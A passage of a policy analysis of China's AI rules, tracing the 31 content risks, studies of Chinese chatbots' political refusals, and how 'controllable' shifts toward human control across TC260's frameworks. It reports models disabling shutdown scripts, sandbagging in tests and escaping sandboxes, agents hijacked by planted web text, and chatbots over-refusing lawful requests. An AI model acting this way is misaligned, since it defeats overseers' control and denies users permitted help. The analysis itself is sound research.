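Counted this way, 23 of the 31 risks concern ordinary protection for users, other people and businesses. The other eight, the political group, are mixed. Three cover terrorism and extremism, ethnic hatred, and violence and pornography, which many democracies also restrict (although Chinese officials apply the word "extremism" widely). Three more are plainly political: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or threats to social stability. The last two, "false and harmful information" and anything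 else the law prohibits, can mean almost anything. So between three and five of the 31 items are political censorship in the usual sense.

That share is misleadingly small, because some items are much broader than others. "Harming the national image" could cover a good deal of modern history and most foreign reporting on China, whereas a chatbot will rarely have a trade secret to disclose. The drafters also gave the groups unequal weight. A provider's keyword library has to cover only the political and discrimination groups, with at least 200 keywords for each political risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. A company could leave privacy and intellectual property out of its keyword filter and still follow the guidance. The bank of questions to refuse also has to cover only those two groups.

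CSET's translators came to a similar view of a draft companion standard on training data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. In their introduction, they note that its idea of safety includes people's physical safety and the prevention of disinformation, but also the censorship of criticism of party rule. Analysts dispute whether this has much in common with what Western researchers call AI safety.

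None of the 31 risks concerns a system that ignores its operator, hides what it is doing or keeps running after someone tries to stop it.

### How released models behave

The standard shows what the government asks for. To find out what companies deliver, researchers have put political questions to their models.

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in up to 100 separate conversations. They took the subjects from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. Asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8% of the time.

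Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who was imprisoned for calling for an end to one-party rule, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. The filters can also block harmless requests. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription nearby praises Mao Zedong.

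On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering. ChatGLM refused least often of the four Chinese models and was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. This fits with regulation having raised the refusal rate, but ChatGLM is a single model from a university, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown cause and effect. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, before the present standard existed.

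In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The researchers gave all 216 versions to four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones.

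In English, the Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China and 24% of the same requests about a foreign country. Kimi drew up an organising plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but refused to do so for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels. The models refused 60% of requests that involved organising other people, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise people even when the activity supported the government.

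Earlier research on Chinese social media found a similar pattern, with censors more concerned about collective action than about criticism. The pattern also matches Article 17, which singles out services with a capacity for "social mobilization". But the models refuse far more than the written rules require. A lawful petition in support of the government is not among the 31 risks, and under the standard a model should answer any question that is neither extreme nor an obvious attempt to obtain illegal material. Companies probably refuse too much because a forbidden answer could harm them far more than an annoyed user could.

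Some of Liu and colleagues' results make the comparison between Chinese and American models less clear-cut. American models refused 23% of the requests about China and none of those about other countries, so a model can treat China differently without a Chinese regulator requiring it. When the team compared political requests with other harmful ones, the difference between the Chinese and American groups was not statistically significant, and it vanished once they left out two permissive American models. When they repeated the main experiment in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about other countries fell from 62 percentage points to about 20. This was partly because the models avoided helping without openly refusing in 23% of their Chinese answers, compared with 2% of their English ones.

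Counting refusals therefore misses some of the control, and American government testers have measured how often models repeat the party's line. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, the same centre found that DeepSeek's models echoed inaccurate party narratives four times as often as American ones. The centre belongs to a government competing with China in AI, but testers' bias would not easily explain the difference between languages.

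The text that models learn from can slant their answers in favour of the Chinese state. Fortune (2026) reported on researchers who gave a model extra training on material scripted by the Chinese state. Beforehand, the model's answers described China as an autocracy. After 64,000 examples, they described it as democratic and cited the party's concept of "people's democracy". The researchers also compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time. Anthropic does not file its models with the CAC, so the slant more likely comes from its training data than from CAC rules.

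These tests all concentrate on sensitive subjects, but *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked models on a wide range of social questions from July to September 2025. DeepSeek flagged only 2.5% of responses in English and 2.7% in Chinese. Many of the refusals concerned free speech and liberalism in China or the persecution of intellectuals. People who use DeepSeek for recipes or spreadsheets may never notice the restrictions.

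### Companion chatbots

In 2026 the government added binding rules for chatbots that act as friends or partners. The CAC and four other departments issued interim measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services on 10 April, effective 15 July (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*). The measures apply to services that imitate a human personality and way of speaking to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists content requirements, safety assessments, measures against addiction, and extra protection for children and the elderly.

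The rules for human-like AI mix aims in much the same way as the 31 risks. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026), an official newspaper report, lists national security and the public interest as aims alongside citizens' rights. The draft of December 2025 banned content that endangers national security or involves illegal religious activities, as well as obscenity, gambling and violence, according to *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2026). But Duan and colleagues, who are lawyers, think regulators now look beyond the content of answers to how human-like AI affects people's minds, behaviour and relationships. For example, a lonely teenager could become dependent on an AI companion even if it never mentions politics.

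### *Anquan* without *kekong*

The word *kekong* does not occur in the Chinese text of either the Interim Measures or the standard GB/T 45654. *Anquan* is in the standard's title and on nearly every page.

The section on output also uses *kekao*, "reliable", and treats safety, accuracy and reliability as separate qualities. Safe output contains none of the 31 risks, and reliable output has a sensible format and enough substance to help the user. The drafters gave two of the formula's three adjectives a working definition for generative AI but left out the third, "controllable". The regulators also left it out of Article 6 of the Measures, which encourages the use of dependable chips and software. The familiar phrase would have been *anquan kekong*, "secure and controllable", but they wrote *anquan kexin* (安全可信), "secure and trustworthy".

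The closest term to *kekong* in these rules appears in the December 2025 draft on companion chatbots. Under Article 3, regulators were to prevent "abuse and loss of control" (滥用失控, *lanyong shikong*). The sentence concerns state supervision of an industry, so *shikong* here probably refers to businesses that regulators can't control rather than a chatbot that its operator can't control.

Content control therefore enters the formula mainly through *anquan* ("safe"). The 31 risks are strong evidence that Chinese officials who ask for "safe" AI want, among other things, AI that does not say forbidden things, but much weaker evidence about what they mean by "controllable" (*kekong*). The date also counts against reading *kekong* as control over speech. Xi used the formula in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared. Its drafters may well have worried about what algorithms showed people, but they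 are very unlikely to have been thinking mainly of chatbots.

Obeying these rules does, however, require controllability in the everyday sense, even if the drafters never use the word. A provider cannot keep 90% of its model's answers acceptable, or retrain the model after a mistake, without a good deal of control over it. An official who has spent years enforcing the rules might naturally take "controllable AI" to mean AI whose output the authorities can correct.

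That official would have a different controller in mind from the one in GB/T 36630, where the user holds rights against the supplier and forced updates are an abuse. Under GB/T 45654, the provider controls the model on the state's behalf and has to watch users, among others. The difference is clearest for models that run on a person's own phone or computer. The provider has to activate such a model through an official channel, install a module that screens its output and keeps logs, and send new keyword lists and security settings whenever the device goes online.

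## Control over autonomous systems: human oversight in Chinese norms and standards

GB/T 45654 does not require anyone to check whether a chatbot obeys an order to shut down, so one that ignores such an order could still pass every test in the standard. Chinese officials and their advisers have addressed this problem in two sets of ethical principles, a technical framework that experts revise every September, and papers that China's diplomats have submitted to the United Nations. Unlike the content rules, these texts use the word *kekong*, and several name humans as the controllers. None of them is binding law in China.

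### From "controllable" to a right to halt

In June 2019, eight months after Xi's speech at the Politburo session, an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published eight principles for governing AI. One is headed *anquan kekong*. The bank supervisor had used this procurement phrase about foreign equipment and source code, but the committee applied it to AI systems themselves. It wanted them to become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, harder to tamper with, and easier for people to audit and trace. This explanation is partly circular, since "controllable" is one of the qualities it lists, and it does not say who should have control.

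The same committee filled that gap in September 2021, when it issued ethical norms for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. Under one norm, which pairs "controllable" with "trustworthy", people should keep full power to make their own decisions. They should also have the right to refuse an AI service, and to stop interacting with an AI system or halt its operation at any time. The norm also requires that AI always stay under human control.

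The rights to refuse and to leave clearly belong to individual users, such as a patient who would rather see a human doctor. The right to halt a system is harder to assign, because one dissatisfied customer can hardly be entitled to switch off a model that a bank uses to assess everyone's loans. It makes more sense as a right of whoever operates the system, but the committee gave it to human beings in general. The committee attached no penalty and no engineering requirement, such as a maximum time for a system to stop, so a company could endorse the norm without building anything.

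ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, defines controllability as a property of an AI system that lets a human or another external agent intervene in how the system functions. This requires less than the Chinese norm, because someone who can adjust a system may be unable to stop it, and the external agent could be another machine, such as a program that monitors a trading algorithm. However, it is a property that engineers can build and inspectors can look for. The definition has little in common with GB/T 36630, in which controllability protects a customer from its supplier.

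### A framework in three versions

The *AI Safety Governance Framework* covers the same problem at much greater length. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, produced it with guidance from the CAC. The framework mainly lists risks and suggests remedies. A new version has appeared each September since 2024, during China's cybersecurity week.

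| Version | Released | Who organised the drafting | How loss of control appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | TC260 | As the last of three "ethical risks" |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre | As a new governing principle, and at the head of an appendix on trustworthy AI |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | TC260, with the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's technical support centre | As a governing principle, and as a fault that some existing models have shown |

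The framework is not binding. The CAC's announcement of the second version, reproduced in English in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, called it a "technical document". It may still matter more than that term suggests. Sheehan and Singer (2025) note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that within four months TC260 had drafted a plan for turning the first version into technical standards, and that some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. They expect China to convert such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does. Labelling is an easier case than human control, though, because an inspector can see at once whether a video carries a label.

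### Version 1.0: one sentence about the future

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) covers all three candidate kinds of control under separate headings. Under the security of AI systems, it lists the danger that "certain countries" might cut off chips, software and tools; under content, threats to "ideological security"; and under ethics, the possibility that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The regulator's experts could therefore distinguish these problems, however officials may interpret the word *kekong*.

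They also used "loss of control" in a more ordinary sense, which doesn't require an AI system to have goals of its own. In a passage on energy, transport, medicine and other practical uses, they warned that misuse or attacks might cause AI systems to degrade, stop or go out of control. A self-driving car that swerves off the road after a cyberattack fits this description.

TC260 proposed little to address the danger of an AI system that copies itself and gathers resources. Its two measures against ethical risks are to filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, and to equip AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments, critical infrastructure and public health, with efficient "emergency management and control measures". The emergency measures would be useful in a hospital whose diagnostic program starts to fail. But a self-copying system is at least as likely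 to emerge in a developer's laboratory, and TC260 did not list laboratories among the key sectors.

The governance chapter calls for AI systems to be registered if their computing and reasoning capacities have reached "a certain threshold" or if they are used in specific industries. It also calls for these systems to have safety protection from design through maintenance. TC260 gave no figure for the threshold and no way to measure reasoning capacity, so a developer could not tell whether its model had reached the threshold.

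In *AI Safety in China #17*, Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, nevertheless credited this version with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", meaning the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The description fits the version's coverage of weapons better than its coverage of loss of control. TC260 told developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training and to trace the end use of their systems, but it described the possible loss of human control over AI in a single sentence.

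### Version 2.0: final decisions and circuit breakers

A year later the drafters added a fifth principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, to the original four. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a *China Daily* report (Jiang, 2025), quotes Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, calling the new version a "major leap". In Wang's view, the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

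An appendix on the fundamentals of trustworthy AI supports the principle. In its first item, which Sheehan and Singer quote, the drafters asked for a human control system at critical stages, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, they suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control". A circuit breaker normally cuts a system off automatically when something exceeds a set limit, and one-click control lets a person stop it with a single command.

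Humans can easily keep final authority over a system that makes a few important decisions, as when a doctor approves each operation that an AI program recommends. Keeping it over an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks by itself, is much harder, because the agent may take thousands of small steps in an afternoon, too many for any employee to consider. Somebody therefore has to decide which stages are "critical", and an agent could do serious damage through a series of steps that nobody had thought worth checking.

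The second version is more practical in other ways. Geopolitechs compares the first to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual, with more than thirty measures for the stages of an AI system's life. For example, companies should be able to roll a model back to an earlier version during development, and should keep logs while a system is running. Both measures would help people regain control after a failure, and a competent software company would probably want them anyway.

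The drafters also set out how to grade risks according to what an AI system is for, how intelligent it is, and how widely people use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the five grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". The scheme was meant as a starting point for regulators in each sector. Ten days after the framework's release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard.

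Two of the three factors, user base and sensitivity of application, suit ordinary accidents better than loss of control. A flaw in a medical program with fifty million users deserves a high grade. But a very capable model may have no sensitive application and only a few dozen users, all researchers at the company building it. Its grade would then depend almost entirely on "level of intelligence", the hardest factor to measure.

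### Hong Yanqing's reading of the formula

Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity specialist and professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote a commentary connecting the second version to the leadership's three adjectives. According to Jiang's English summary, Hong says the new principle is meant to ensure that the evolution of AI remains "safe, reliable and controllable". This means guarding against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development, and keeping AI firmly under human control. Hong thus specifies who should control AI (humans) and what the danger is (AI escaping their control). Xi's 2018 sentence left out both.

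This is strong evidence that a Chinese specialist can use the formula to mean human control, in a commentary that state media were willing to report. Hong also explicitly named the extreme risks. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong considered them one of the most important additions to the framework because they brought existential dangers, including AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour, into policy.

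The commentary is much weaker evidence of what Xi's drafters had in mind seven years earlier. Hong was explaining a principle from 2025, when the framework's drafters were already worried about runaway AI, and the formula was natural to quote in support of it. A year before Hong, Yang had read the same three adjectives as a call for laws and ethical rules. The two readings are compatible, since a rule can require a stop button, but Yang's does not assume that the machine itself is dangerous.

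Hong also applied the adjectives to AI's evolution, which recalls the "controllable development" of the State Council's 2017 plan. A government could control the course of a technology through decisions about funding, exports or what companies may release, and still be unable to stop a particular model that is already running.

### Version 3.0: models that resist shutdown

In 2024, TC260 described loss of control as something that might happen "in the future", but by September 2026 it was writing about incidents. Two months earlier, Xi had made what DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* calls his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. Also in September, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* published a brief on how the CAC had flagged such risks.

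TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a new place for the problem, among the flaws inherent in models, next to made-up answers and weak safeguards. A model may break rules in order to finish a task, the drafters wrote. It may obtain system privileges without permission, deceive the people testing it, hide what it can do or refuse a user's instructions. A separate box gives examples from industry reports:

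- Some models did not stop when users told them to shut down, and edited or disabled the shutdown script so that they could continue their task.
- Some detected that they were in a test, and then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some exploited weaknesses in a test environment to break out of it, and intruded into real outside systems to raise their scores.

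The first example poses a problem for the one-click control in the previous version. A stop command works only if the model cannot change whatever carries it out. If the command is a script on a computer where the model has permission to edit files, the model can delete the script, and the operator's click will have no effect. The switch has to be somewhere the model cannot access, such as a separate machine that can cut off the model's computing power. The second example also affects the grading scheme, because an assessor who relies on test results may underestimate a model that hides its abilities.

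TC260 concluded that such behaviour poses new challenges for the "operational controllability" (操作可控性) and "interruptibility" (可中断性) of AI, and for the validity of safety tests. Here *kekong* is a technical term for whether people can direct a running system, and the drafters use a separate word for whether people can stop one. This meaning is close to the ISO definition and does not concern suppliers or forbidden content.

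Although specialists wrote it as a technical text on AI safety, the same document uses *kekong* in different senses elsewhere. The preface repeats an official guiding principle, to "ensure safety and controllability" (确保安全可控), without specifying who exercises control. The first governing principle encourages regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which companies are allowed to make mistakes with new products, as a mechanism whose "risks are controllable" (风险可控). This is the weak sense also used for bank loans and local debt. A later chapter says the sandbox itself should be "controllable" (可控), presumably by the regulator.

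The framework's opening statement of aims also differs slightly from the leadership's formula. In 2026, as in 2024, TC260 wants to foster AI that is "safe, reliable, fair and transparent", which leaves out "controllable". The fifth principle, a page later, explicitly requires that AI always remain under human control. *Shikong* there clearly refers to the behaviour of AI agents, whereas in the draft rules on companion chatbots it probably referred to an industry that regulators could not restrain.

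### Agents that follow the wrong person

The third version has a separate section on the risks of agents and an appendix on how to manage them. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained why in a state television interview published in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen said that since late 2025 large models had gone beyond answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that what an agent does online can now affect the physical world.

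TC260 sorted the dangers by the parts of an agent. An agent's identity and permissions may let it use tools or open files that it should not. It may misunderstand an instruction or drift from the goal when planning. Attackers may poison the outside tools it calls, and may corrupt its memory or steal sensitive data stored there.

Many of these dangers involve a human attacker, who might steal an agent's credentials or plant text on a web page that hijacks its goal. The agent then acts for the attacker instead of its owner. If the system is interruptible, the owner can still stop it, but the phrase "under human control" does not describe the problem, because the attacker is also human.

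Another entry covers agents that nobody has hijacked. TC260 wrote that an agent pursuing a legitimate task may break the rules, form the intention to attack a computer system, and carry out the attack by itself. In the worst case, this could cause a large security incident without warning. TC260 attributed the risk to a combination of weak limits on the model's behaviour, poor isolation and too little live monitoring.

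Failures can also spread between robots and other machines that use AI. In a warehouse or a fleet of drones, one unit that goes out of control may disrupt the others through the protocol that coordinates them. Operators might therefore need a way to stop all the machines at once, as well as each one individually.

### Who checks

Wen described the third version as a yardstick. Companies are not legally required to follow it, but regulators can measure their conduct against it, and those that comply may also win more trust from customers. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from China National Radio, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies said that companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should carry out spot checks.

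Much of the testing this would require does not exist yet. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's technical support centre, said in the same report that compliance testing was incomplete and that China urgently needed routine professional tests of safety guardrails and for poisoned training data and back doors in open-source components. GB/T 45654 sets pass marks for a chatbot's answers, but there is no comparable threshold for how reliably an agent must stop.

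Other measures have not closed the gap. China added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in late 2025, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the revision created no new legal requirements. According to the same issue, new guidelines on responding to AI emergencies set up procedures and assign institutional roles but mention frontier risks only briefly. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, and several partners released a set of safety commitments for companies. The technology news site IT之家 reports that these add a promise to guard against frontier risks, which the 2024 version lacked. CAICT said it would follow up with disclosure and testing, but the commitments cover only companies that choose to sign.

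Not everyone in the system thinks the matter is urgent. CAICT has also proposed ranking AI risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity, in a report summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. It gave chatbot data leaks medium priority. It ranked self-aware AI and loss of control "medium-low" because it thought them extremely serious but unlikely in the near term, though worth monitoring for the long term. The shutdown incidents in the third framework make that ranking look dated, at least for the milder forms of loss of control, since a model can disable a script without being self-aware.

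### Weapons that a human can stop

China's diplomats have used similar language about weapons, with narrow definitions. In a 2018 position paper for the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, China listed five basic features of the weapons it thought the talks should cover. These weapons are lethal, act without human involvement throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately whatever the circumstances, and can learn from their environment and develop in ways that exceed human expectations.

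A weapon would need all five features to meet the definition. A drone that finds and kills people by itself but has a working abort command would therefore fall outside it, as would one that cannot be recalled but never learns. Few armies would want a weapon that they could not stop and that killed at random, so a ban based on this definition would restrict them very little.

In 2022 China used the definition to divide autonomous weapons into two categories. Weapons with the five features were "unacceptable", while others were acceptable, even if highly autonomous, as long as they were always under human control. China said this control included the ability of people to suspend the weapon at any time and compliance with the basic principles of the law of war. A soldier would not have to approve each target. This requirement is weaker than the one in the civilian framework three years later,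 which gave humans "final decision-making authority".

An earlier Chinese paper on military uses of AI in general, from December 2021, puts more weight on responsibility. It asks states to keep people involved throughout a weapon's life cycle, to train operators, and to treat humans as ultimately liable. These are sensible requests, but holding a commander liable for a weapon does not ensure that anyone can call it back.

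All three papers were proposals to other governments. They contain no orders to the Chinese army and no test of whether an operator could intervene in time. China's clearest commitment on military AI is also its narrowest. In 2024 Xi agreed with US President Joe Biden that humans must stay in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

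## How Xi Jinping repeated and reworded the formula, 2023 to 2026

The nuclear agreement between Xi and Biden explicitly puts humans in control, which the 2018 formula does not. Between 2023 and 2026, Xi used both kinds of wording about AI, sometimes in the same speech. If Xi's drafters regarded them as equivalent, the later sentences about human control would explain what "controllable" means. Judging whether they did requires attention to small details of the Chinese texts and to the audience.

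### The BRICS remarks and the Global AI Governance Initiative

On 23 August 2023, Xi told the leaders of BRICS (then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) in Johannesburg that he wanted AI to become "more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable", in the foreign ministry's English version (Xi, 2023, *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*). This added "equitable" to the three adjectives of 2018.

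China named the same four qualities in October 2023 in its Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles addressed to all governments. The Initiative calls for continually improving the safety, reliability, controllability and fairness (*anquanxing, kekaoxing, kekongxing, gongpingxing*, 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性) of AI technology. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary on AI governance, quotes this phrase. The suffix *-xing* (性) works like the English "-ity".

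The grammar differs slightly from that of 2018, when Xi told officials to "ensure" that AI was controllable, as if it either was or wasn't. The Initiative treats controllability as something that engineers or governments can increase. That fits a technical property, such as how quickly an operator can stop a system, but it would also fit independence from suppliers, which GB/T 36630 measures with a score.

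Xi's audience included India and Brazil, and he is very unlikely to have been asking them to help put the world's AI under China's control. If he had the supplier meaning of "controllable" in mind at all, he could only have meant that each country should control its own technology, which is roughly the "right to technological autonomy" that Zhao proposed two years later.

By 2025 Xi had returned the formula to three adjectives and moved "fair" to a separate statement of the direction in which AI should develop.

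The Initiative also asks developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, and to ensure that it always remains under human control. An expert committee had put the same requirement in its ethical norms of 2021, so when Xi spoke of human control in 2026, Chinese officials had known the phrase for at least five years.

### The nuclear understanding of 2024

Xi and Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They agreed on the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, and both governments recorded the agreement in their written accounts of the meeting.

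The understanding calls for human control of a decision. The two leaders did not say that AI must stay out of early-warning systems, or that an officer must be able to switch off the software that recommends targets. A president could make the final decision and still rely on a machine for all information about the attack. The understanding therefore does little to clarify the word *kekong*, which Xi had applied to AI itself. It does show that Xi was willing to name humans as the controllers when the subject was narrow enough.

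### Two uses of *kekong* in April 2025

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025, with a lecture by Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. The first, in 2018, was about the technology's current state and direction, while the second was about "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI. CSET translated the official account, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), and CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* sets the Chinese beside an English version.

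*Kekong* appears twice in the Chinese text. One use is in a paragraph on research, after Xi admitted that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies. He wanted the country to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software, and to build an AI hardware and software system that was *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "independent and controllable".

The formula comes three paragraphs later. Xi said that AI brought unprecedented risks, and told officials to hurry up with laws, policies, norms for its use and ethical principles. They were also to build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The sentence ends:

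> 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控

This is word for word the clause of 2018, "ensure that AI is safe/secure, reliable and controllable".

The separation is stronger evidence than anything in the 2018 readout that *kekong* does not mean independence from foreign suppliers. In 2018 Xi wanted core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands", and a reader could take *kekong* as a formal way of saying the same thing. In 2025 the drafters used *kekong* in both places but added *zizhu* ("independent") only where they discussed chips and software. They would hardly have needed the extra word if *kekong* alone meant independence from foreigners.

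The two paragraphs also differ in what is to be controlled and how. One covers chips and basic software, whose supply a foreign government can cut off. The usual instruments for dealing with that, government purchasing and intellectual property, appear with taxation and education in a separate paragraph on policy support. The risk paragraph includes none of these. It lists monitoring, warning and emergency response, which are better suited to a technology that is already in use and might go wrong.

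None of this proves that Xi meant to leave suppliers out. GB/T 36630 is almost entirely about suppliers, and its title has *anquan kekong* without *zizhu*, so Chinese officials can use *kekong* without *zizhu* and still be referring to suppliers. Dependence on foreign chips would also fit in a paragraph about risk, and TC260's first framework had already listed it as a risk. An official could watch for signs of an embargo, warn companies about it and have an emergency plan ready.

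The formula and "independent and controllable" were both set phrases by 2025, so the drafters may simply have put each one in its usual paragraph without comparing the two. On balance, the readout makes it unlikely that the formula was mainly about suppliers, though they could still be one of several risks it covers.

The separation doesn't show which of the other two meanings is intended. Chinese officials speak of monitoring, warning and emergency response for floods and epidemics, but also for outbreaks of anger on social media. They would need such a system for a runaway AI agent, but also for a popular chatbot that started repeating a banned slogan.

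The change in Xi's wording also gives some support to Yang's view that controllable AI means AI subject to proper rules. In 2018 Xi mentioned laws and ethics in the sentence after the formula, but in 2025 he put them at the start of the sentence containing it, as a means of making AI safe, reliable and controllable.

### One sentence becomes two in July 2026

On 17 July 2026, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which China had combined with a high-level meeting on AI governance. In his speech, he repeated the 2025 sentence about risk in two parts, using one as advice to all countries and the other to describe what China does at home (Xinhua's full Chinese text, 2026).

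| | April 2025, to the Politburo | July 2026, advice to all countries | July 2026, on China's own practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Laws, policies, norms for use, ethical principles | Laws | Laws, policies, norms for use, ethical principles |
| Technical systems | Monitoring, risk warning, emergency response | Monitoring, risk warning, emergency response | None mentioned |
| What these should ensure | AI is safe, reliable and controllable | AI is always under human control | AI is safe, reliable and controllable |

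Xi's drafters almost certainly worked from the 2025 sentence. The three technical systems come in the same order, and the passage on China's own practice repeats an opening phrase about grasping the "trends and laws" of AI development.

In 2025 monitoring, warning and emergency response were supposed to help make AI controllable. In 2026 the same measures were supposed to help keep it under human control, and the verb was again *quebao* ("ensure"). The drafters may therefore have regarded the two aims as more or less the same.

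The argument is weak if it rests only on the list of measures, because the same measures can serve different ends. A city may justify its fire brigade in one document as protection for residents and in another as protection for historic buildings, but this does not make "residents" and "historic buildings" synonyms.

The heading of Xi's advice comes closer than any of the other texts to explaining the word "controllable". It reads *qianghua fengxian yishi, quebao anquan kekong* (强化风险意识，确保安全可控), "strengthen risk awareness and ensure safety and controllability", and the list of measures under it ends with AI "always under human control". Xi thus used *anquan kekong* to summarize a passage in which human control is the final aim.

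Human control is only part of what the heading "controllable" covers. Xi also asked governments to prevent the abuse and malicious use of AI, which can happen even when a system does exactly what its user tells it to. In the official English version of *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he then objected to "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint China commonly makes about American restrictions on chip exports. The argument over supply therefore comes up under this heading, but Xi presented it as a criticism of other countries' behaviour and did not ask for AI itself to be independent.

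Xi discussed the values and culture that AI systems convey in a different part of the speech, his third piece of advice. He said there that AI should not erode the world's different civilisations, and that "humanity's common values" should shape the values of AI. If the layout of the 2025 readout counts against the supplier meaning, then the layout of this speech counts against the content meaning to a similar degree.

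The new phrase is also vague about who the controller is. The Chinese word *renlei* (人类), humankind, excludes a machine that directs itself but includes any person, whether a user, an engineer or an official of the CAC. A chatbot would therefore be under human control if a regulator could correct every answer it gave.

Near the end of the speech, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more precisely governments must judge how to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve measures to "prevent loss of control" (防范失控). DigiChina called this Xi's first known mention of such risks in connection with AI. Xi had asked at the beginning of the speech how people should get along with machines that begin to think, so a natural reading of *shikong* ("loss of control") here is a machine that escapes its operators. But Xi did not describe such a machine or say who should stop it.

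### Washington, 24 September 2026

Xi said twice on the same day in Washington, in different words, that humans should control AI. At the White House welcoming ceremony, according to a *People's Daily* report (2026), he described China and the United States as major AI countries with the ability and responsibility to develop and manage the technology well. He said they should ensure that the development of AI is *shizhong shou kong yu ren, zaofu yu min* (始终受控于人、造福于民), "always controlled by people and of benefit to the people".

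*Shou kong yu ren* is close in meaning to *kekong*, and both contain the character *kong*, "control", but the longer phrase adds who has control: *yu ren*, "by people". It is also stronger in one respect, since *kekong* means only that somebody could control a thing, while *shou kong* means that somebody does.

The phrase also resembles one Xi used in 2016, when he complained that China was "under others' control" (*shou zhi yu ren*, 受制于人) in core technologies. There, *ren* means other people, in effect foreigners. Xi's 2026 sentence is about people in general and presents their control as desirable, so the meaning of the character for "people" depends heavily on context.

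In this sentence, people are to control the development of AI, as in the State Council's 2017 plan. Controlling development is not the same as being able to stop a particular model. Xi had just said that it was up to the two countries to manage the technology.

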